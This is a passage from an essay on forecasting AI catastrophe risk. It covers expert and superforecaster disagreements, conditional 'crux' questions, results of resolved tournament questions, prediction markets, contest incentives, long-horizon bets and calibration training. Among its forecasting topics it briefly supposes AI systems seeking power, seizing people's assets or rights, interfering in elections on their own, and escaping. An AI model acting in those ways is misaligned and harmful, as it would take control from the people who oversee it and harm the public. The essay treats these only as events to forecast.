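Combining the pair's views gives a 22% chance that evaluators reach the conclusion, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they took the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in points.)

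Even this one point comes entirely from Blake's doubts about the short run. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's own 31.5%, and 20.9 using Blake's 15%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the two will disagree more than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but that sceptic gives the finding only a 1% chance.

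The concerned participants disagreed about which way the finding should move their estimates. One added ten percentage points because it would mean powerful AI was arriving sooner. Another would be slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030. A third couldn't tell how the two effects would balance out. Organisers who want to use a crux to decide which beliefs should change need people to commit to a direction beforehand. These participants did so, but an outsider could not draw a clear lesson from their answers.

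For both groups, the most informative question before 2030 was about the opinions of people like themselves. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate had risen to at least 5%, and the concerned from whether three of five named safety researchers had halved theirs. That halving would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. If everyone is waiting for trusted colleagues to change their estimates, these questions again require forecasters to predict opinions, though it may be sensible to learn from colleagues who have seen new evidence.

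Several popular topics turned out to have no value for the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. This was partly because of how the questions were worded. For example, many participants thought 4% growth could happen without AI, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

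The results look more favourable when Rosenberg and colleagues take each person's own best question, whose median value was 5.3% of an oracle's for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics. But choosing the highest of more than thirty estimates, most made in ten minutes, will tend to pick out a person's mistakes as well as her real cruxes. The questions may also miss what matters most to each side. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so asking them the same conditional questions may not reveal how each thinks.

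The study also lacks forecasts for combinations of events. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if evaluators find power-seeking AI, then AI can probably also write and deploy other AI. The forecasts don't show whether several surprises together would move a sceptic much further than any one of them, or would add little after the first.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Perhaps the questions could be better. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then described plausible events that would change that estimate a lot. Interviewees could arrange the events in a tree, in which one event makes another more or less likely. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews.

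Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value than any of the website questions. The table gives the top five of each kind, with values averaged across the superforecasters.

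| Question from the interviews | Share of an oracle's value | Popular question from a website | Share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Success in aligning very advanced AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets or rights in one country | 3.55% | AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
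| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers must shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were worth nine times as much on average as those from the websites (p = 0.025). But the websites were not trying to help anyone forecast extinction, so their questions are a weak comparison. Even the best question resolving by 2030 is worth less than 4% of an oracle. With only eight raters, one or two people with unusual views can also change an average a lot.

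Harm from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions and 7% of those on the websites. Faster AI progress made up 36% of the interview topics and 48% of the website topics. Progress may be more common on the websites because it is easier to measure than harm. To resolve the question about assets and rights, for example, someone would have to establish that AI systems had frozen assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or had done one of several similar things.

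The method is slow and expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also plan to check after 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted. This matters because every value in the table depends on people correctly predicting their own reactions. Someone who says in 2023 that an alarming event would multiply her estimate by ten may find reasons in 2029 to treat that event as a special case.

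### Thirty-eight questions from the XPT

The XPT offers a direct test of whether short-run accuracy is evidence of long-run accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results of the September 2025 follow-up report.

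Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
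|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so both groups expected a much longer wait.

If these four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong. Treated as a single surprise, they shift the odds by a factor of about three. The right figure is somewhere in between. It favours the experts, but they also thought these outcomes were unlikely, giving them less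 than a one-in-four chance on average.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in both examples the institute reports. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

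Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and this also held for experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

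Individual participants failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend. For a government that wants better short-run forecasts, this suggests that combining people's answers is more useful than deciding which group to believe.

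The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

### What a correlation near zero can show

This result weakens the argument that AI risk must be low because the best forecasters think so. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than AI experts, but within the XPT, forecasting well up to 2025 was not associated with either a low or a high estimate for 2100.

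However, the evidence is weaker than "no correlation" may make it sound. Suppose more skilled forecasters do give lower estimates of AI risk, with a correlation of −0.3 between skill and estimate. The researchers can't observe skill directly, only scores, which partly reflect luck. If scores on any two questions have a correlation of 0.03 (an invented but plausible figure), the total score over 38 such questions would correlate with skill at about 0.73. The researchers would then expect a correlation of −0.22 between scores and estimates.

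But some of the questions overlap, such as those on AI benchmarks. If the 38 questions contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the expected correlation shrinks to −0.15. With 120 forecasters, roughly the number who answered the XPT's questions on AI risk, chance alone would often produce a correlation that large, so a moderate relationship could be missed. A strong relationship would be easier to detect, since a true correlation of −0.6 would still appear as about −0.3.

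Combining scores across subjects could also hide a relationship between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk. A forecaster who expects technology to change quickly might do well on the AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, and she may also worry more about AI. A forecaster who expects little change would have the opposite record on these questions, so both could have average total scores. Separate correlations for each subject would help, but each would depend on even fewer questions, many of them with the same underlying cause.

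Questions about unlikely events, such as the XPT's on AI catastrophe by 2030, are little help in judging forecasters if the events don't happen. A period without a nuclear attack or an engineered epidemic can't show which forecasters would have recognised the danger in a worse period.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-run risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by only about 9%. The outcome also depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI, so a forecaster could predict the technology correctly and still get the question wrong.

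### Forecasts that AI has already caught up with

LEAP asks about AI progress more often than the XPT did, and some of its forecasts soon looked too low. In its fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected in five years. The institute noted that the question could no longer resolve below 33%.

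A reader commenting on the report points out that this set had only 15 hard problems. Earlier leading models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. A model that solves five out of 15 could have an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The forecasts were clearly too low, but this result alone can't establish by how much. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and their forecasts look much better so far than the median.

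The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panelists who do best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. The XPT test used the same idea, but LEAP can repeat it as new results come in. The institute would need to avoid choosing the top panelists based on a few benchmarks that all rose together, because that might mainly select people who are optimistic about AI capabilities in general.

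Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but this falls short of beating them. For the entry from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but do not rule out a difference.

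Good Judgment, the company that awards the title of superforecaster, rejects the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in July 2024, when individuals worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is reasonable. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

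The comparison also raises a problem for choosing long-run advisers by their short-run scores. If matching superforecasters on ForecastBench earned a forecaster the same trust on questions about 2100, people would have to give AI systems' estimates of extinction the same weight. The 241 language models described earlier gave a median of 10%, well above both groups' medians for extinction in the XPT. Few people would accept the 10% on those grounds. They would reasonably object that predicting ordinary events is a different task, and that objection also applies to human forecasters.

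### Errors about capability and errors about harm

Most of the forecasts that have proved too low are about what AI can do. This alone doesn't establish that superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe are also too low, because a low estimate of harm may come from expecting slow progress or from expecting people to cope with fast progress.

The adversarial collaboration helps to separate these reasons. Its participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. If we assume for simplicity that an existential catastrophe is possible only once such AI exists, then becoming certain of its arrival would raise the sceptics' final forecast only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. The gap would still be around 170-fold.

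Timing complicates the calculation, because the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. One sceptic said he would think quite differently about the risk in the 22nd century or later. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%, though those outcomes included a large fall in human wellbeing as well as extinction. A sceptic who sees AI advance much faster than she predicted has good reason to wonder whether a danger she expected centuries from now might come sooner.

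Advances in capability may not change a sceptic's mind. If AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried. The sceptics' forecasts would change more if AI interfered in an election of its own accord or if someone developed technologies that could kill everyone. Election interference would raise the median sceptic's forecast to between 1% and 1.5%, but the sceptics gave it less than a 0.5% chance of happening by 2030.

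Organisers therefore have to choose between questions about capability, which resolve often, and questions about harm, which are more relevant. Forecasts about AI's consequences for business fall between the two but have their own problems. The median LEAP expert expects very large data centres to reach a combined 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Some panelists attribute the building boom to a financial bubble, and others to AI that will greatly increase companies' revenue. Both groups could correctly predict 92 gigawatts, but their explanations have very different implications for what happens next.

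Someone who credits the XPT's experts with being less wrong about capability can use that evidence without adopting their view of harm. In the XPT's follow-up survey, both groups gave extinction a higher probability if AGI arrives by 2070 (1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts). If recent progress has made AGI by 2070 look close to certain, both groups' answers suggest moving to these figures. The choice between 1% and 6% depends on what would happen after AGI arrives, which the benchmarks can't settle.

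## The case for money at stake: prizes, markets and bets

A survey panelist who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10% loses nothing if she hasn't thought about it, and her guess counts as much as anyone's. Suppose she pays 10 cents for a contract worth $1 if the disaster happens. If the true probability is 2%, she can expect to lose 8 cents on every contract, and anyone who knows better can profit by selling to her. She has a reason to do some research first, and if she has no idea what the probability is, she can choose not to bet.

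Betting also gives people a reason to reveal what they know. Reciprocal scoring discourages a forecaster from using a fact that the other team has missed. In a market, she can profit from that fact, and her trades push the price towards her view.

Some evidence suggests that rewards for accuracy make people more careful. In Karger and colleagues' experiment of June 2021, people who could win $100 for accurate forecasts made smaller errors than people who could win a prize only by luck. But participants didn't risk their own money, so the experiment is better evidence for paying for accuracy than for betting.

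### Markets and scored polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) traces much of the enthusiasm for these markets to the theory of efficient markets. In a truly efficient market, nobody could make a better forecast than the price by combining polls or other information.

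Markets do well against opinion polls. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, and the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. But pollsters ask people how they intend to vote, not what they think will happen. A fairer comparison is with a scored poll, in which forecasters state probabilities and receive Brier scores.

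*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or scored polls, where they forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But according to Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from polls of teams of up to 15 people, combined by a formula that gave more weight to skilled forecasters.

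*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later study by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), found no statistically significant difference between team polls and a market with an automated trader that is always willing to buy or sell. The choice of people mattered much more, with small groups of top forecasters beating crowds three times their size in both formats. The automated trader also helped, especially on questions that attracted few traders, which could be useful for obscure questions about AI.

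These experiments ranked traders by their earnings, so they compare two ways of collecting forecasts but can't isolate the effect of losing one's own money. Atanasov and colleagues also cite evidence that markets can work well without real money. They note that in the earlier experiment, markets did worse than team polls when the outcome was months away and about as well in the last few weeks. This pattern is discouraging for the use of markets on questions about 2050.

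A market price also depends on who has the money. Under one standard assumption about traders' attitudes to risk, it equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose traders who share the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 (0.38%) have nine times as much money as traders who share the AI experts' median (3%). Ignoring for now that nobody could collect on extinction, a contract paying $1 if it happened would trade at about 0.64 cents. If beliefs stayed the same but the experts' side had nine times as much money instead, the price would be about 2.7 cents.

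### Why contests reward exaggeration

When only the top places win prizes, a forecaster may care about beating her rivals as well as about her own score. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled such a forecaster and found that she should usually report a more extreme probability than she believes.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and her rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she sees a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance to 80%.

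A forecaster in the middle of a group is in an even worse position. Suppose three people honestly put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, 0.35% and 2%, and the organiser will pay only the one with the best score. If there is no catastrophe, the lowest forecast wins, and if there is one, the highest wins. The forecaster who says 0.35% can't win either way, but if she said 0% instead, she would believe she had a 99.65% chance of winning.

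Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Prizes by lottery

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. They propose a lottery instead. Each of n forecasters starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to her score:

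chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the others' average score).

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which means reporting what she believes. The table shows the forecaster who believes 80% when her rival reports 90%.

| She reports | Her chance if the best score wins | Her chance in the lottery |
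|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Honest reporting gives a forecaster the best chance of winning the lottery, but only by a small margin. Even a perfect forecaster can at most double her starting chance, so among 100 entrants she would win at most 2% of the time. For small probabilities, the incentive to be honest almost disappears. With a $10,000 prize and 100 entrants, someone who believes the probability is 0.38% but reports 3% loses only about 7 cents in expected winnings.

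A second version of the lottery is better at finding the best forecaster. The organiser holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But forecasters are sure to be honest only if they think they could learn nothing about the other questions from the answer to one. Questions about AI benchmarks don't meet this condition, because one surprisingly capable model can change the answers to all of them.

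Witkowski and colleagues also show that, under some technical conditions, no contest of this kind can rank people by the log score and still make honest forecasting the best strategy, because the score's penalties have no limit. This is unfortunate for forecasts of catastrophe, since the log score penalizes errors about small probabilities more heavily than the Brier score does.

### When ordinary contests are honest enough

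Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that exaggeration can still improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest with many questions, although organisers often assume otherwise. They also show that a forecaster with a clear lead has the opposite temptation, because she can protect her lead by moving her forecasts towards everyone else's.

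In a hypothetical contest, 32 independent questions each have a true probability of either 30% or 70%. One forecaster knows these probabilities, and her rivals say 50% every time. If she reports the true probabilities, she wins as long as no more than 12 of the less likely outcomes happen, which gives her an 87% chance. If she reports 40% and 60% instead, she wins with up to 14, and her chance rises to 97%. The contest therefore gives its only informed forecaster a reason to send the organiser worse forecasts.

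Monroe and colleagues prove that a forecaster with a large enough lead always gains by hedging like this, however many questions there are. In a very long contest she would almost certainly win anyway, so the gain is tiny, and a forecaster who cares at all about accuracy might ignore it.

They also identify conditions under which two rivals will be nearly honest. Each must think she has a reasonable chance of winning, very roughly between 20% and 80%, and be unsure what the other will report. In that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to her chance of winning, so trying to win is almost the same as trying to maximize her expected score. But with more than two strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others. In an extended version of the paper, Monroe and colleagues suggest that this again tempts people to exaggerate. They recommend showing contestants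 less of the leaderboard, so that nobody knows she is far ahead or far behind.

### What forecasting sites rewarded in 2021

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked for misaligned incentives on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. In one set of simulations, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against about 30 others in a five-question contest. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she forecast honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. The incentive to distort forecasts shrank considerably once a contest had about ten questions.

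They found a more serious error in the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. The sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, but if the event happened early, they counted the few days before it as the whole period. Suppose a question runs for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark but can't happen after that. If it happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast determines only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets her best expected score by reporting

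0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% as the score-maximizing forecast for an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They seem to have entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%, which is still far too high. Many questions about AI harm can likewise resolve as Yes at any time but as No only at the deadline. The remedy is to weight each day's score by that day's share of the planned period, even if the question closes early.

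Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government tournament where its superforecasters became known, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. The company said its superforecasters' own platform used a proper scoring rule.

Prizes can also discourage people from sharing information. Metaculus offered $50,000 for a tournament on AI progress, and the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant after the first round drew few comments. A top-ten forecaster described to Sempere and Lawsen commenting less over time, especially in contests with money, after realising that it was better not to share. Organisers could instead reward a group for its joint accuracy, which would give its members a reason to help one another.

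In a 2020 reply to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, an earlier post by Sempere and Lawsen, someone from Metaculus said that paying people in proportion to their accuracy would effectively be betting and so run into legal problems. The site planned to use more than 20 questions per contest instead. It has since changed how it pays in at least one contest, the Metaculus Cup, where each person's share of the prize money now depends on their score, so people who finish just outside the top few no longer get nothing.

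Even sharing a fixed sum in proportion to scores would leave a small distortion. Witkowski and colleagues point out that each point earns more when the other entrants do badly, which encourages people to give surprising outcomes a higher probability than they believe. The effect should be slight in a contest with many entrants and questions.

### Collecting on a catastrophe

Most questions about AI risk concern events that people would survive. If an AI-driven event kills 50 people, a trader who bet on it can collect her money. A market on extinction has the same problem as a scoring rule, because nobody would be left to collect. The price could therefore be zero even if every trader thought the risk was high. Some Metaculus users, who forecast for points, have joked about giving low probabilities on extinction questions for the same reason, and one active user suspected that several of them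 weren't joking.

Two people who disagree about whether AI will end the world can still bet on it if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic gives the worried person money now, and the worried person repays more later if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

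Doubling the money in 13 years equals about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2%, the bet would make financial sense for him only if he put the risk above about 35%. At 4%, the threshold would be about 17%. The terms therefore give only a rough lower limit for his estimate, and he may have had other reasons to bet so small a sum.

For people whose views differ less, the gain would hardly cover the cost of the paperwork. Suppose a sceptic lends $100 until 2050 and could otherwise earn 4% a year, which would give her $256.33. If she agrees with the XPT superforecasters that the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 is 0.03%, she needs a promised repayment of at least $256.41. A borrower who agrees with the AI experts' 1.1% would promise up to $259.18. Their combined gain is less than $3, and the lender would probably worry more about whether the borrower will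 still be solvent. The borrower also benefits from being right only if she spends the money before extinction instead of saving it to repay the loan.

### Money tied up until 2050

Long contracts can stay mispriced even when everyone expects to be alive to collect. If a trader believes that a disaster by 2050 has a 1% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if the disaster doesn't happen costs 95 cents, she expects to get 99 cents back. That is a gain of about 4% in 24 years. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn her 156% over the same period, so she has no good reason to correct the price.

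The table shows the most she would pay for each side of the contract if she plans to hold it to the end and cares only about her average return.

| Length of contract | Most she would pay for "No" | Most she would pay for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 99.0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| 2 years | 91.5 cents | 0.92 cents |
| 5 years | 81.4 cents | 0.82 cents |
| 24 years | 38.6 cents | 0.39 cents |

On the 24-year contract, she wouldn't trade at any "Yes" price between about 0.4 and 61 cents. In practice she might buy earlier, hoping to sell at a profit when other people adopt her view. But she would then be betting on their opinions as well as on the disaster.

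In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts*, Page and Clemen (2013) found that real market prices were fairly well calibrated when an event was close, but that markets overpriced unlikely outcomes and underpriced likely ones when it was distant. A market would probably overprice a distant, unlikely AI disaster for this reason, but it would underprice extinction because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

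Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, started paying interest on money in open contracts, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. It will take years to gather enough results to tell whether this makes long-range prices more accurate. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, Maresca (2026) tested the idea with simulated traders run by large language models. He varied whether a contract lasted four days or two years and whether it paid interest, but gave the traders the same information about the event in each case.

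| | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait moved prices away from the true probability by only 0.72 percentage points. Earlier theory implied about six points, and Page and Clemen had found between 4.7 and 10.9. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem and that interest helps mainly by bringing in more money.

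This is encouraging for contracts of a few years, but less so for those that run to 2050. At 4% a year, tying up money costs about 8% over two years and 156% over 24. The simulated traders may also have been more rational than people are. Real traders may compare the interest with what they could earn on shares, and the sites pay interest on a contract's current value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts whose price then halves earns interest on only $250.

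Another way to shorten the wait is to bet on a later forecast. A contract could pay out in 2031 based on the probability that forecasters then assign to a disaster by 2050. Tying up money for five years costs about 22%, and forecasters in 2031 will know more than people do today. But if they make the same mistakes as today's forecasters, a trader who sees the risk correctly will earn nothing for it.

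### Insurance, bonds and interest rates

Insurers and investors already put money behind estimates of rare disasters, usually for a few years at a time. In a catastrophe bond, investors lend money and receive extra interest, but lose some or all of the loan if a specified disaster happens. Suppose a bond covered LEAP's harm event, which the median expert gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that risk is about 4% a year. Investors who agreed with the estimate would want at least four percentage points of extra interest, plus something for the risk of losing everything. Investors who accepted two points would be showing that they thought the experts' figure was too high.

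Such a bond could be renewed every year at a new price, so nobody's money would be tied up until 2050. It would be hard, though, to separate investors' estimate of the risk from the extra return they demand for bearing it. A bond that pays six extra percentage points of interest could reflect a 4% annual risk and a two-point reward, or a 2% risk and a four-point reward.

Insurance premiums have a similar problem and are even less informative about the largest disasters. An insurer that promises to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion. Its premium may reflect how likely it thinks damage is to reach $1 billion, but not how far beyond that the damage could go.

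Interest rates might cover the remaining cases, because even the risk of extinction affects how much people want to save. Someone who thinks the world has a 1% chance of ending each year should want about one percentage point more interest before saving. If enough investors became worried, long-term interest rates would rise.

The forecasts in the XPT are far too close together to distinguish using interest rates. Spread evenly over 78 years, the AI experts' 3% risk of extinction by 2100 is about 0.039% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%. The difference would change interest rates by roughly 0.03 percentage points, and rates can move more than that in a day. The concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, or about 0.29% a year. An effect of that size on interest rates might be noticeable, but inflation and government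 borrowing could easily hide it.

Even a clear rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to cause a disaster, so either expectation would push rates up. Low rates are more informative because they suggest that investors expect neither, provided investors have thought about it.

### Traders with inside knowledge

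The people who know most about the dangers of an unreleased AI system often work for the company that built it. Suppose an employee sees a worrying internal test and estimates a 30% chance of a serious incident this year, while the market price implies 5%. If she can buy $10,000 of contracts at 5 cents each, she will receive $200,000 should the incident happen. Her purchases would push up the price, which would warn people who have never heard of the test.

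But she would be using her employer's secrets, and the people who sold her the contracts would lose money to someone they had no chance of beating. If other traders expect this to happen often, they will stop trading, and fewer people will be there to correct the market's other mistakes. An employee may also be able to influence the outcome. If she has bet that an incident will happen, she has a reason not to report a fault. A company can avoid this danger by banning its staff from trading, but the price will then mostly reflect what outsiders believe.

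Outsiders can manipulate prices too. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll by an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the pollsters wanted publicity and perhaps betting profits, but the firm denied trying to move the market. A false report of an escaped AI system could move prices in the same way, and it might take outsiders longer to check than a poll.

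## Whether faster feedback makes experts better calibrated

Money and points give a forecaster a reason to try harder, but she has to see how her earlier forecasts turned out to learn what she is getting wrong. Weather forecasters get this feedback more often than almost anyone.

### Rain, general knowledge and football

The US National Weather Service has included a chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn the outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, describe American programmes in which forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked forecasters for a temperature range and the probability that the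 temperature would fall inside it.

Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Some data suggested that weather forecasters were not overconfident in this way, but it was unclear whether this was due to training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantities they predict.

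In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to teach calibration in a laboratory. Volunteers answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, gave the probability that each answer was right, and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The volunteers had probably learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 80% where they would once have said 95%. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

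Forecasters learn different things from a list of outcomes than from a summary of their own calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of twenty events and twelve happen. No single outcome shows her that 70% was too high, and she may not count them up. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and compared several kinds of feedback. Showing people their own calibration made them better calibrated and less prone to give probabilities that were too high. But a calibration summary contains no information about the subject being forecast, so it won't improve a forecaster's discrimination.

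Practice on unrelated questions can also help. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes an exploratory study of 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general calibration training, in its more challenging version, modestly improved their calibration and their Brier scores. The researchers compared students who were similar in other respects, but unmeasured differences could explain part of the result.

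The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores on geopolitical questions by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. Both groups could see how their questions resolved, so the difference measures the effect of training, not feedback.

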